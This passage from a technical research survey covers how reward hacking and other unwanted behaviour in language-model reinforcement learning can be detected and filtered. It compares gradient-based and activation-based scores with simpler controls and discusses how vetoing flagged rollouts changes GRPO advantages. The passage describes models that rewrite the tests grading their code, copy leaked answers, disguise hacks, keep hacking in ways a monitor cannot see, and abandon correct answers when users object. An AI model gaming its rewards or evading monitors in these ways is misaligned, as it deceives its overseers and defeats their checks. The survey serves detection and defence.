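Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers from that checkpoint, and kept those that earned the reward. They then removed the suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model to imitate the rest. This filtered the data for supervised fine-tuning but did not screen rollouts during reinforcement learning.

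The BigMath and code models were versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Their figures include only answers that pass the test with altered leaks, while the AR-LSAT figures are ordinary test accuracy.

| Training | BigMath | Code | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on clean data | 48.4% | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
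| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on data filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on data filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

GRIFT gave the best result of the three selection methods on every task, but it accounts for only part of the recovery from 5.7% to 37.1% on BigMath. Stopping early alone preserved 30.5%. Fine-tuning on a random selection added 1.5 points, and selecting with GRIFT instead added another 5.1. Of the BigMath answers that GRIFT kept, 88% passed the test with altered leaks, compared with 71% for TRACE.

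### A trusted validation set as the target

GradAlign starts from examples of what the developer wants. It scores whole problems, not single rollouts, and repeats the following procedure every ten training steps:

1. Have the current model answer each problem in a small, trusted validation set several times.
2. Compute the advantage-weighted gradient of these answers and average it over all the validation problems. This is the target.
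3. Do the same for each candidate training problem, but keep the problems' gradients separate.
4. Rank the candidates by cosine similarity to the target, and train on the top quarter.

The method relies on the validation gradient pointing towards higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the expected length of a problem's gradient but not its direction. With graded rewards, the direction can shift. In their counterexample, the three possible answers earn rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient points along (−4, −1, 5) and the normalised one along (−2, 0, 2). The cosine between them is 0.98, so the shift is small in this case.

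In the experiment with random rewards, half of the 5,120 candidate problems in each round were corrupted, meaning their rewards were unrelated to the answer. Of the problems GradAlign selected, 18% were corrupted at the start and 30% by step 100. With a common rule, choosing problems the model solves about half the time, 82% of the problems selected at the start were corrupted, because random rewards also mark answers correct half the time. The model trained with GradAlign averaged 44.4% on the held-out competition problems, compared with 37.2% for random selection.

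In another experiment, only 12% of the candidates came from the target task, a number puzzle called Countdown. GradAlign selected the top 5% of candidates, and 93% of its first selection were Countdown problems. Test accuracy reached 34.0%, compared with 10.4% for random selection, and was 32.7% with ten validation problems. The gain was smaller on a large collection of web problems, where the average over several tests rose from 45.0% to 47.1%.

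Yang and colleagues put the extra computation of selecting problems at about 65%. Each round, their method generates 16 answers to every candidate problem, or 81,920 rollouts in total, and computes their gradients. It then trains the model on 163,840 rollouts from the 1,280 selected problems. A screen for rollouts would avoid the extra generation because it would score answers already produced in training.

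The scores are noisy. When Yang and colleagues computed them twice with different random answers, the two sets had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Part of this noise matters less for a screen, because a rollout's gradient is exactly what that rollout contributes to the update. But the target would still vary with the validation answers.

GradAlign's corrupted problems were useless but not designed to do harm, and their gradients tended to be nearly perpendicular to the target. A reward hack could align with the target if the same exploit also works on the validation problems, so the validation set has to be free of that exploit. Even then, comparing gradients with the target would not reveal a behaviour that leaves validation accuracy unchanged, such as flattering the user.

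### Where to set the threshold

Shu and colleagues drop rollouts that score below zero against a desirable target. If a screen instead dropped rollouts that score above zero against an undesirable target, it would discard about half of the harmless ones, because a rollout unrelated to the target is about equally likely to score above or below zero.

GradAlign keeps a fixed share of the candidates, which works for choosing the best data, but the number of rollouts a safety screen removes has to depend on how many are bad. A veto that always removed the top 1% would take out five of 512 rollouts per step. It would lose five useful rollouts if none were hacks, and would let at least 466 hacks through if 92% were.

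A developer could instead score rollouts from an environment without the loophole and set the threshold so that only a small share of them exceed it. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 is bad and 80% of bad rollouts exceed the threshold. If 1% of harmless rollouts also exceed it, only about 7% of the vetoed rollouts are bad. If 0.1% do, about 44% are bad. The looser threshold may still be acceptable, since it removes only about 1% of the training data. The developer would have to repeat the calibration as the model changes, and the clean rollouts used for it would have to resemble those from real training.

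### Where a target for misalignment could come from

The simplest target is the gradient of a transcript that shows the behaviour, but the context matters. Nautiyal trained a model to produce a nonsense word in response to a trigger, then compared the gradient of that word's tokens with two targets. One came from the word as it occurred in the model's own responses, and the other from the same word placed artificially at the start of a reply.

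| Training run | Cosine with target from real responses | Cosine with artificial target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

In the third run, the artificial target pointed the wrong way, so a veto based on it would have favoured the rollouts that taught the word. These figures cover only the word's tokens. Establishing whether scores for whole rollouts track the behaviour is harder and requires tests against other explanations.

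A single transcript also has features unrelated to the behaviour, such as its topic and style, that affect its gradient. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by contrasting several answers to the same question. The researchers took a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, sampled ten answers to each test question, and had another model rate them. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the question's average rating. If a harmful answer has the gradient (5, 4) and a harmless one has (5, 1), weights of +1 and −1 give a sum of (0, 3), which removes the part the two gradients share.

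They then scored the fine-tuning data, all of which was bad advice. Removing the 20% with the highest scores and retraining lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores were therefore informative, but most of the misalignment remained. The approach also requires a model that already misbehaves, and the scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

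A target can also come from inside the network. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a direction *v* in a layer's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". The target is the gradient of the trait's strength on a test prompt *x*:

$$V=\nabla_\theta\,\langle v,\,a(x;\theta)\rangle$$

where *a* is the layer's activation. A training example scores highly if learning from it would make the trait more active on that prompt. In tests on four fine-tuning datasets, each half misaligned, filtering with these scores reduced the trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds. Simply measuring how strongly each example activated *v* took 57 seconds, and such shortcuts often worked about as well as influence functions. A developer who has a reliable activation direction may therefore gain little from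 gradients.

Activation directions may also stay usable for longer than gradient targets. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) scores rollouts with a shortcut-taking direction extracted from the model before reinforcement learning. Directions re-extracted after training, with and without hacking, had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the original.

The direction to compare rollouts against could also come from a run known to be clean. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the main direction of the weight updates stayed fairly constant in a clean run, with a similarity of about 0.8 between steps 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. A screen could look for rollouts that push away from the clean direction, but rollouts that teach useful new skills might do so too. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues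 found a similar problem in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), where they tracked seven alignment-related activation directions across checkpoints. Harmless fine-tuning could also cause large shifts, although the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning.

### Behaviours without an example

All the targets above require a known loophole, a named trait or a trusted reference. Behaviour that nobody has seen or thought to name is harder to screen for. A target built from known hacks might detect a new hack if both push the weights in similar directions, but none of these experiments tested that.

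Relying on the hacks that a monitor can recognise may also lead models to hack in ways it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gave a monitor a deliberate blind spot and penalised every hack the monitor detected. The models still hacked at a high rate in the ways it could not detect. A veto differs from a penalty, but it has the same blind spot if its target comes only from detected hacks.

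Clustering can reveal groups that nobody has named, if they are large enough. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clusters projected gradients to find different solution strategies in unlabelled data. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) broke down the gradients of 5,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shared components. The clearest ones corresponded to ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction and short factual questions. Adding one component to the weights raised the use of bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, so at least some of these components control behaviour.

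Only 43 of the 500 components had a coherence above 0.1, which indicates that the examples behind them had at least modestly similar gradients. A typical component drew on about 100 examples, and Rosser warns that the dataset may not cover rare behaviours. An exploit that appears in one rollout in 1,000 would supply about five examples in a dataset of that size, probably too few to form its own component.

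Some behaviours may not come from any identifiable bad examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons correct answers when the user objects. Training on about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although none of the pairs showed the behaviour openly. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an activation-based score ranked highest did not lower the rate. Further tests implied that more than 70% of the data could be removed without weakening the effect.

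This was preference training and the score did not use gradients, but a per-rollout veto would have the same problem. If each of 512 rollouts scored 0.02 against a target and the threshold were 0.5, the screen would veto none of them, even though their scores would add up to 10.24. Because inner products add, a developer who already had the right target could detect the model's combined movement by comparing the summed gradient with that target.

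## Testing whether the score tracks the behaviour

A screen can compute every inner product correctly and still veto the wrong rollouts, because a score can correlate with a behaviour without measuring what caused the model to learn it. A developer can check for this on a small model, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to screen a large run. In the most careful check found so far, BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal compared gradient scores with simple controls during GRPO training and found other explanations for most of the gradient scores' apparent success.

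### A behaviour with a known cause

Testing a score requires knowing which rollouts taught the behaviour. Nautiyal therefore planted a behaviour, training Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The training began with ten supervised examples, because GRPO can only reinforce a word that the model sometimes writes. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts each. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a reward bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". The reported base rates imply that about 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts received the bonus.

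In an earlier version of the experiment, where the bonus was available throughout training, Nautiyal also retrained the model without the rewarded rollouts. The share of test prompts on which the model used the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out an equal number of other rollouts changed nothing. The rewarded rollouts therefore caused at least the part of the behaviour that reinforcement learning added to what the model had learned from supervised training.

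### Gradient size

The first comparison used one sketched gradient per training step. Each method ranked all the rollouts, and its precision is the share of its roughly 1,500 top-ranked rollouts that had earned the bonus. The ranges cover three runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Ranking | All steps | Early steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the target | 0.383–0.421 | 0.451–0.473 |
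| Simplified version of TRAK | 0.384–0.415 | 0.441–0.482 |
| Gradient size, no target | 0.385–0.422 | 0.450–0.466 |
| Random order | 0.081–0.100 | 0.443–0.476 |

Over all steps, the targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance. Ranking by gradient size alone did about as well, and in two of the three runs it matched or beat the best targeted method. Among the early steps, no method did noticeably better than random order. The scores roughly identified when the bonus was available, rather than which rollouts earned it. Picking rollouts at random from the early steps would have been more precise than any of the methods was over the whole run.

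Part of this follows from the design. All 16 rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so even a perfect ranking of the steps could reach only 0.55 to 0.58. A per-rollout screen doesn't have that limit, but the reason gradient size did so well applies more widely. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, any group of *n* rollouts with unequal rewards satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{advantage}_i^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(r_i-\text{mean}(r))^2}{\text{std}(r)^2}=n$$

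When advantages are normalised by the group's standard deviation, their squares add up to 4 for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and also for rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0. They add up to 0 for a tied group. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups have mixed rewards, although the gradients of the log-probabilities also vary in length. The planted bonus gave mixed rewards to groups that would otherwise have tied. A reward hack that works only sometimes has the same effect, but so does any question that the model sometimes answers correctly without cheating.

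Gradient size can also distort the results of a screen that scores each rollout separately. The gradient of a rollout unrelated to the target still has a small accidental inner product with the target, and this grows with the gradient's length. A threshold will therefore flag some rollouts only because their large advantages make their gradients long. A veto score should include size, but a test has to show that direction improves the score beyond what size alone achieves.

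### Fluency and unstable results

Nautiyal next sampled new answers from the checkpoint at step 100 and computed a separate gradient for each. The measure was AUC, the probability that an answer with the planted word scores higher than an answer to the same prompt that lacks the word. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

By step 100, 82% to 93% of the answers contained the word. An answer without it was unusual for the model, so its tokens had lower probabilities. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which Nautiyal calls fluency, was therefore a fairly good predictor of the label. In all three runs, fluency did at least as well as every gradient score computed on the same answers. In the third run, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the better of two direction scores.

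This confound should weaken when the behaviour is less common, and fluency was indeed least predictive in the run where the fewest answers contained the word. The relation might even reverse while a hack is still rare, because the hack would then be the improbable answer. A score that tracks improbable text would flag it, along with every unfamiliar but legitimate solution.

To remove fluency, Nautiyal subtracted the part of each score that it predicted linearly. The target was the gradient of a sentence containing the planted word minus that of the same sentence with a neutral word. The results were:

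| Run | Direction | Direction, new samples | Gradient size | Gradient size, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.726 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.629 | Not repeated | 0.737 | Not repeated |

Gradient direction was informative in the second and third runs, and gradient size in the first and third. Nautiyal had decided beforehand that direction should clearly beat both chance and size, and no run met that standard. The second run also shows that a single set of samples can mislead. Its 95% confidence interval for direction, 0.55 to 0.70, reflected only the variation within one set of answers, and new answers from the same checkpoint gave 0.53.

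Even a stable AUC of 0.63 would be of little use for a veto. If the scores of harmless and bad rollouts were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless rollouts would catch only about 3% of the bad ones.

### The signal in a few tokens

In all three runs, the gradient of the planted word's own tokens did point partly towards the target built from the model's real responses. This signal disappeared when the software added the gradients of all the other tokens in the answer.

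A rough calculation shows how severe this dilution can be. Suppose a behaviour occupies five tokens whose combined gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target, and all token gradients have the same length and are otherwise unrelated. The cosine for an answer of 100 tokens is then

$$0.2\times\sqrt{5/100}\approx 0.045$$

and for a rollout of 4,000 tokens it is about 0.007. That is barely above the typical noise of 0.004 in a sketch of 65,536 numbers.

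A screen could score individual tokens or short passages and flag a rollout by its highest score instead of its total. Forward-mode differentiation already produces the per-token numbers needed. The threshold would have to be stricter, because a long rollout has thousands of chances to produce a false alarm. No study found so far has tested this approach.

The planted word may also be an unusually easy case. It has its own entries in the model's tied embedding matrix, so its gradient is concentrated, whereas the gradient for a habit such as flattery may not be.

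BehaviorTrace is also limited to one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one planted word, and all its per-rollout results come from step 100. The per-rollout test with fluency removed covered only the cosine score, and it used newly sampled answers because the training logs had kept hashes of the original rollouts instead of their text. A simple text search finds the planted word, so the experiment can show how gradient scores fail but not how much they would add for a behaviour that leaves no trace in the text.

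### Why gradient fingerprints did better

A difference in task may explain why the fingerprints of Wang and colleagues identified reward hacks with F1 scores of around 80%, which seems to contradict these results. A leaked answer can affect how the model produces its whole solution, so the evidence may extend over hundreds of tokens. The altered-leak labels for mathematics and code also reflect what an answer depended on, not whether it contains a certain word.

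The method avoids two of the problems that BehaviorTrace exposed. Clustering needs no target, so it can't be misled by one built from the wrong context, and scaling every fingerprint to length 1 removes differences in gradient size. Wang and colleagues also found no clear difference between hacks and genuine answers in gradient norm or in the number of characters, words and sentences. They concentrated on checkpoints where hacking had not yet become dominant, which should weaken the fluency confound. However, the surface features they name don't include the probability the model gave each answer.

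Question difficulty is another possible confound. Answers to easy questions are more likely to pass the altered-leak test. The clusters contain answers to many questions, so they may partly separate easy questions from hard ones. Comparing only answers to the same question, as Nautiyal did, would rule this out.

The result also depends on the clustering method and its settings. On the mathematics task at step 10, k-means had an F1 score of 0.75 with two clusters and 0.63 with four, and some other algorithms scored 0.57. A fair test has to fix such choices before anyone sees the labels. Wang and colleagues repeated the clustering with four random seeds and got similar clusters, but this doesn't show how much a new training run would change the result.

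### Signals that need no backward pass

A gradient screen also has to beat methods that use less computation, such as scores based on the model's hidden states. *From Rebound to Remedy* evaluated such a score on models that could rewrite the tests grading their code. Its shortcut direction is the average difference in hidden states between paired sentences about everyday situations. For example, one sentence might describe closing a support ticket without fixing the problem, and the other might describe fixing it. Rollouts that rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction than other rollouts, with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57.

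The method then changes the rewards before GRPO turns them into advantages. If a rollout's score is *z* standard deviations above its group's average, the more effective version computes

$$r' = r\,\bigl(1-2\,\sigma(z)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and leaves rollouts below the average alone. Although the paper describes this as a discount, the factor is negative for every positive *z*. At *z* = 1, the full reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. The paper also says that the score uses the last token of the prompt. All answers in a group share that token, so *z* would always be zero, and the code presumably reads a later one.

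With this change, the rate of hacking after training was 24.9% instead of 99.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% instead of 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A penalty from a language model that only read each rollout did almost as well, with rates of 31.6% and 23.6%. That isn't surprising, because rewritten tests are visible in the text.

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states without naming a behaviour. For each pair of answers to the same question with different rewards, it subtracts the final hidden state of the lower-reward answer from that of the higher-reward answer. A small network, retrained at every step, maps these differences into a space where most of them point the same way. Each rollout's score is the sum of its pairs' deviations from the average direction, and the method replaces outliers with other answers to the same question. This adds about 1% to the time of a training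 step and takes 300 to 500 MB of extra memory.

Average accuracy in mathematics rose slightly, from 39.8% to 40.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 54.8% to 55.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately flipped 5% of the rewards, the smaller model reached 38.2% instead of 37.0%, and the corrupted rollouts were concentrated among those with high scores.

That concentration may partly reflect how many pairs each answer belongs to. If one of 16 answers earns a reward, it belongs to 15 pairs, while each of the others belongs to one, so its total will be high even if none of its pairs deviates much. This happens when a reward is flipped on a question that the model otherwise gets wrong. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over the pairs instead of summing them, accuracy fell to 39.5%, slightly below ordinary training. Ranking rollouts by their number of pairs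 would be a useful control, as would ranking them by gradient size. The method also measures disagreement with the majority, so once most successful answers are hacks, the honest ones could become the outliers.

The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a small negative result. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to copy from the prompt a wrong number that the grader accepted. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, detected this with an AUC of 0.998. But the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, and checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time. Before the model started writing, the probe was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.565.

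When the grader also required written steps, the model learned to do the calculation instead of disguising the hack. This result comes from one run per setting on a toy task, and the larger models that Wang and colleagues trained did learn to disguise their hacks.

Text classifiers can also be inexpensive. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trained a small text encoder that cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much per rollout as a language model acting as judge. The encoder had an AUC of 0.947 and the judge 0.951. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless rollouts, the encoder caught 83% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%. If one rollout in 1,000 were a hack, fewer than 2% of flagged rollouts would be hacks, so the encoder is better suited to choosing rollouts for closer inspection than to vetoing them.

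Hidden-state scores may depend on the text. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, the AUC of linear probes on hidden states fell by 8 to 38 points after the researchers removed the passages that revealed the behaviour. A developer should run the same check on gradients, which also depend on the text. The best evidence that gradients add information beyond hidden states comes from Wang and colleagues, whose gradient fingerprints outperformed even a supervised classifier on the same layers' hidden states at most of the training steps. There is little reason to run a backward pass to detect hacks that are visible in the text.

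### Behaviours spread over the data

All these tests are designed to find a limited set of rollouts responsible for a behaviour, but some behaviours may not have one. Blank and colleagues found that filtering preference data did not reduce sycophancy, and traced the behaviour to the models that had written the answers. In nearly half of the data, a 32-billion-parameter model had written every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Training on pairs of this kind produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Training on the same text with the preferred and rejected answers swapped produced a rate of 0.6%.

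This was not visible in the individual pairs. Preferred answers agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and rejected answers 6.4%. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the preferred one in 10.6% of cases. In earlier work, using the attribution method to filter out 30,000 examples had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, so the method wasn't simply too weak.

Small scores can add up even when none reaches the threshold, but the sum is noisy. Suppose each example's score against the right target averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1. Over the 512 examples in one training step, the sum averages about 10, with a standard deviation of 23, so it provides little evidence. Over 75,000 examples, roughly the fewest that produced the full level of sycophancy, the sum averages 1,500, with a standard deviation of 274, which is easy to detect. A developer would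 have to track the sum over many steps and respond by changing the data source or the reward, because there would be no particular rollouts to veto.

It isn't clear how common this is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the pressure to agree was more localised, varying with the subject and with whether the user's claim was valid. Blank and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after preference training left the rate of sycophancy about the same.

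### A test procedure

Nautiyal's checklist covers gradient size, the best achievable result, full coverage of the weights, realistic targets, fluency and repeated runs. The procedure below puts those checks in order and adds a comparison with detectors that need less compute, a test on a behaviour that leaves no recognisable sign in the text, and a test at the threshold the screen would use.

1. Plant two behaviours in a small model, one that a text search can find and one that it can't, such as reliance on a leaked answer. Save the text, advantage and gradient sketch of every rollout. Compare the number of saved rollouts with the number expected, since Nautiyal discovered that one run had silently resumed from an old checkpoint.
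2. Retrain without the rollouts that earned the planted reward, and again without an equal number of random ones. Continue only if the first change weakens the behaviour much more than the second.
3. Confirm that the sketch includes the weights and tokens involved in the behaviour. Build the target from places where the behaviour occurs in the model's own answers.
4. Calculate chance and the best result that any score could achieve with the saved data. Set the pass mark between them before looking at the scores.
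5. Score the rollouts at several checkpoints, including one where the behaviour is still rare. Compare only answers to the same question.
6. Rank the same rollouts by gradient size, fluency, length, a hidden-state direction and a text classifier. The gradient score should beat the best of these, or catch bad rollouts that they miss.
7. Repeat the scoring with new samples from each checkpoint, and repeat the training with at least three seeds. Judge the score by its worst result as well as its average.
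8. Measure how many bad rollouts the score catches at the threshold that the screen would actually use.

Doing the original training and both kinds of retraining with three seeds each takes nine runs per behaviour. At the size of Nautiyal's experiment, those nine runs would produce 144,000 rollouts. That is less than 3% of the number in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, and the rollouts would come from a far smaller model.

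Step 8 needs more harmless rollouts than estimating the AUC does. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 0.1% of harmless rollouts, a developer has to score about 3,000 of them without a false alarm. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, even a score with an AUC of 0.97 catches only about a third of bad rollouts when the threshold flags 0.1% of harmless ones, compared with about 63% when it flags 1%.

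## Acting on flagged rollouts and the effect on later training

When a rollout's score exceeds the threshold, the simplest response is to drop its gradient, which the two-pass veto does by setting the rollout's factor to zero. A factor between 0 and 1 reduces the gradient's weight. The developer can also project the update, removing the part that points in certain directions, or send the flagged gradient to separate parameters and delete those after training.

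The toy group of four rollouts from the first section shows how these differ. The first coordinate represents calculating and the second represents copying. The screen has flagged the rollout that copied successfully.

| Response | Change in the weights that the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) |
| Drop the flagged rollout | (2, −1) |
| Halve its weight | (2, 0.5) |
| Project copying out of the whole update | (2, 0) |
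| Send it to removable parameters | (2, −1) |

Projection stops the model from learning to copy, but it also removes the part of a failed copy's gradient that would discourage copying. In this one step, removable parameters give the same result as dropping the flagged rollouts. Over many steps the two methods differ, because the model keeps using the removable parameters while it generates new rollouts.

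### What false alarms cost

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 rollouts are bad, and that the screen flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Removing every flagged rollout discards 80 bad ones and 495 good ones, so only 14% of the removed rollouts are bad. The share of bad rollouts in the update falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and the developer loses 5% of the good data.

Losing 5% of rollouts may be acceptable, but they are unlikely to be a random 5%. A score that grows with the advantage will flag rare successes on hard questions more often than routine successes, and the model has the most to learn from the rare ones.

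The 575 vetoed rollouts also waste generation. At 4,000 tokens each, they contain 2.3 million tokens, of which 2 million belong to good rollouts. Getting 10,000 accepted rollouts would require generating about 10,610. If generation takes 72% of a step, as in one of the runs described earlier, the extra rollouts make the step about 4% longer, not counting scoring time. Stopping rollouts early can save generation. *Selective Rollout* (2026) does this to reduce the number that end with zero advantage, and its training runs finished 10.7% faster. A screen that uses the reward can't make this saving, because it has to wait for the finished rollout.

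Halving the weight of flagged rollouts instead of dropping them would keep the equivalent of about 248 good ones. It would also raise the total weight of bad rollouts in the update from 20 to 60, because each caught one would still count at half weight.

### What dropping does to the rest of the group

At these rates, 61% of groups of 16 rollouts would lose at least one if flags were independent. By the time a rollout is dropped, GRPO has already used its reward to compute the other rollouts' advantages. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so dropping a successful hack, which has a positive advantage, leaves the remaining advantages with a negative sum.

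Consider a group of 16 with four hacks that earn a reward of 1 and twelve honest attempts that earn 0. The screen catches three of the hacks. To see what the model learns, imagine that it has one adjustable number, which sets the probability *h* of hacking. Raising that number slightly raises the log-probability of a hack in proportion to 1 − *h* and lowers that of an honest attempt in proportion to *h*. The push towards hacking is then

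$$(1-h)\sum_{\text{hacks}}\text{advantage}_i\;-\;h\sum_{\text{honest}}\text{advantage}_i$$

With *h* = 1/4, the calculation gives:

| Treatment | Advantage of the missed hack | Advantage of each honest failure | Push towards hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| Drop three, keep the old advantages | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.03 |
| Drop three, recompute the mean only | 2.13 | −0.18 | 2.13 |
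| Drop three, recompute mean and standard deviation | 3.46 | −0.29 | 3.46 |

A plain veto keeps the old advantages, which creates a problem that better detection doesn't fix. Even if the screen caught all four hacks, a push of 1.73 toward hacking would remain, because the update would still discourage the twelve honest attempts and this model's only alternative is to hack. The fraction of the original push that remains equals the hack's share of the group, so it is small for a new exploit and large for an established one.

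Recomputing everything removes that push when the screen catches every hack, since the remaining rewards are all equal. But if one hack gets through, its advantage doubles, because it is now the group's only success. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that, with two-valued rewards, a success's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. Catching 75% of the hacks in such a group therefore removes only half of the push.

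*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* uses the rule in the third row, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the mean but keeps them in the standard deviation. The paper explains that flagged rollouts tend to have high rewards, so using the ordinary mean would make the advantages of the remaining rollouts negative on average, which it found undesirable for stable performance.

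With graded rewards, including flagged rollouts in the group mean can reverse the sign of another rollout's advantage. For example, a group might contain two hacks that earn 1 each, a partly correct answer that earns 0.5 and a wrong one that earns 0. The mean is then 0.625, so the update discourages the partly correct answer. Excluding the hacks lowers the mean to 0.25, and the update encourages that answer instead. *MC-GRPO* (2026) documents such sign flips in small groups, where the mean depends heavily on which rollouts it includes.

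A developer who wants to reduce a rollout's weight should scale down its advantage, not its reward. In a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful rollout has an advantage of 1.73. Cutting its reward to 0.1 leaves the advantage at 1.73, because the reward's distance from the group mean and the standard deviation it is divided by both shrink tenfold.

Dropping flagged rollouts may also be too weak a response once a hack is common. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programming problems where a model could replace the tests that graded it. The experiments began with a Qwen3-4B checkpoint that hacked in 24% of its rollouts, and used a stricter checker on a third of the apparent successes. When a group's only successes were hacks, giving the caught hacks the reward of an ordinary failure reduced every advantage to zero, much as dropping them and recomputing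 the advantages would. A larger penalty, chosen to reverse the advantages exactly, drove hacking to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs, provided the checker examined groups with the fewest successes first. With the ordinary failure reward, checking those groups first worked no better than checking groups at random.

However, a penalty requires reliable flags. At the 14% precision in the example above, it would discourage 495 good rollouts along with 80 bad ones.

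*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) notes that replacing dropped rollouts changes which prompts the model trains on, whereas dropping them without replacement mainly changes the scale of the loss, which Adam largely absorbed in the paper's runs.

### Filtering that speeds up learning

The best evidence that removing rollouts by gradient score can help comes from filters designed to increase reward. Hu and colleagues built such a filter on their single-round attribution method. They score each record with the ghost dot-product, discard some of the records with negative scores, train on the rest and collect new data.

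In six control and navigation tasks, PPO with the filter matched ordinary PPO's best result in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Most of the policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units. Discarding every record with a negative score often worked less well than discarding only the worst ones. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, discarding the worst eighth of the negative records reduced the rounds needed by 28% on average, while discarding all of them reduced the rounds by only 9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effects of individual records don't add up.

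The language-model test trained GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. Each round had 256 continuations of 30 tokens. Scoring them took only 2 seconds, and removing about half cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. The model converged to a higher reward than with ordinary training, in about a quarter of the time.

These savings would be much smaller for long reasoning rollouts, where generation takes up more of each step. Generation took less than 2 seconds per round here, whereas optimisation took 86 seconds because the software went through the data four times with one rollout per minibatch. If training takes 17% of a step, halving the training time shortens the step by about 8%.

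### Rollouts that look harmful but help later

A score for one round can be a poor guide to later effects, even on reward. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, removed single records from LunarLander training and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Some records that seemed harmful in the short term had helped stabilise the lander and improved the policy in the long run, while others showed the reverse.

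RL-IF estimates a record's effect on both the later updates and the data that the changed policy collects. It starts with the change Δ in the weights that removing the record would cause, and carries it forward through each later update:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Bigl(I-\tfrac{\eta}{b}H\Bigr)\Delta_{\text{old}}+S\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *H* is the summed curvature of the loss over a minibatch of *b* records, η is the step size, and Δ_start is the change at the beginning of the current round. The matrix *S* describes how a different policy would have collected different data, and it applies only from the next round onwards. The final score is the inner product of Δ with the gradient of the target function.

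To test the scores, Liu and colleagues removed random subsets of data, retrained with new rollouts and compared the results with the predictions. In Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking and running tasks, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the single-round score. Leaving out *S* made almost no difference in these tasks. It made a larger difference in FrozenLake, a small grid world, where the correlation with the effects of removing single records was 0.69 for the full method, 0.46 without *S* and 0.54 for the single-round score.

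Their filter, RINSE, uses the version without *S*. It works in windows of up to five rounds:

1. Train normally through the window and save the data and updates.
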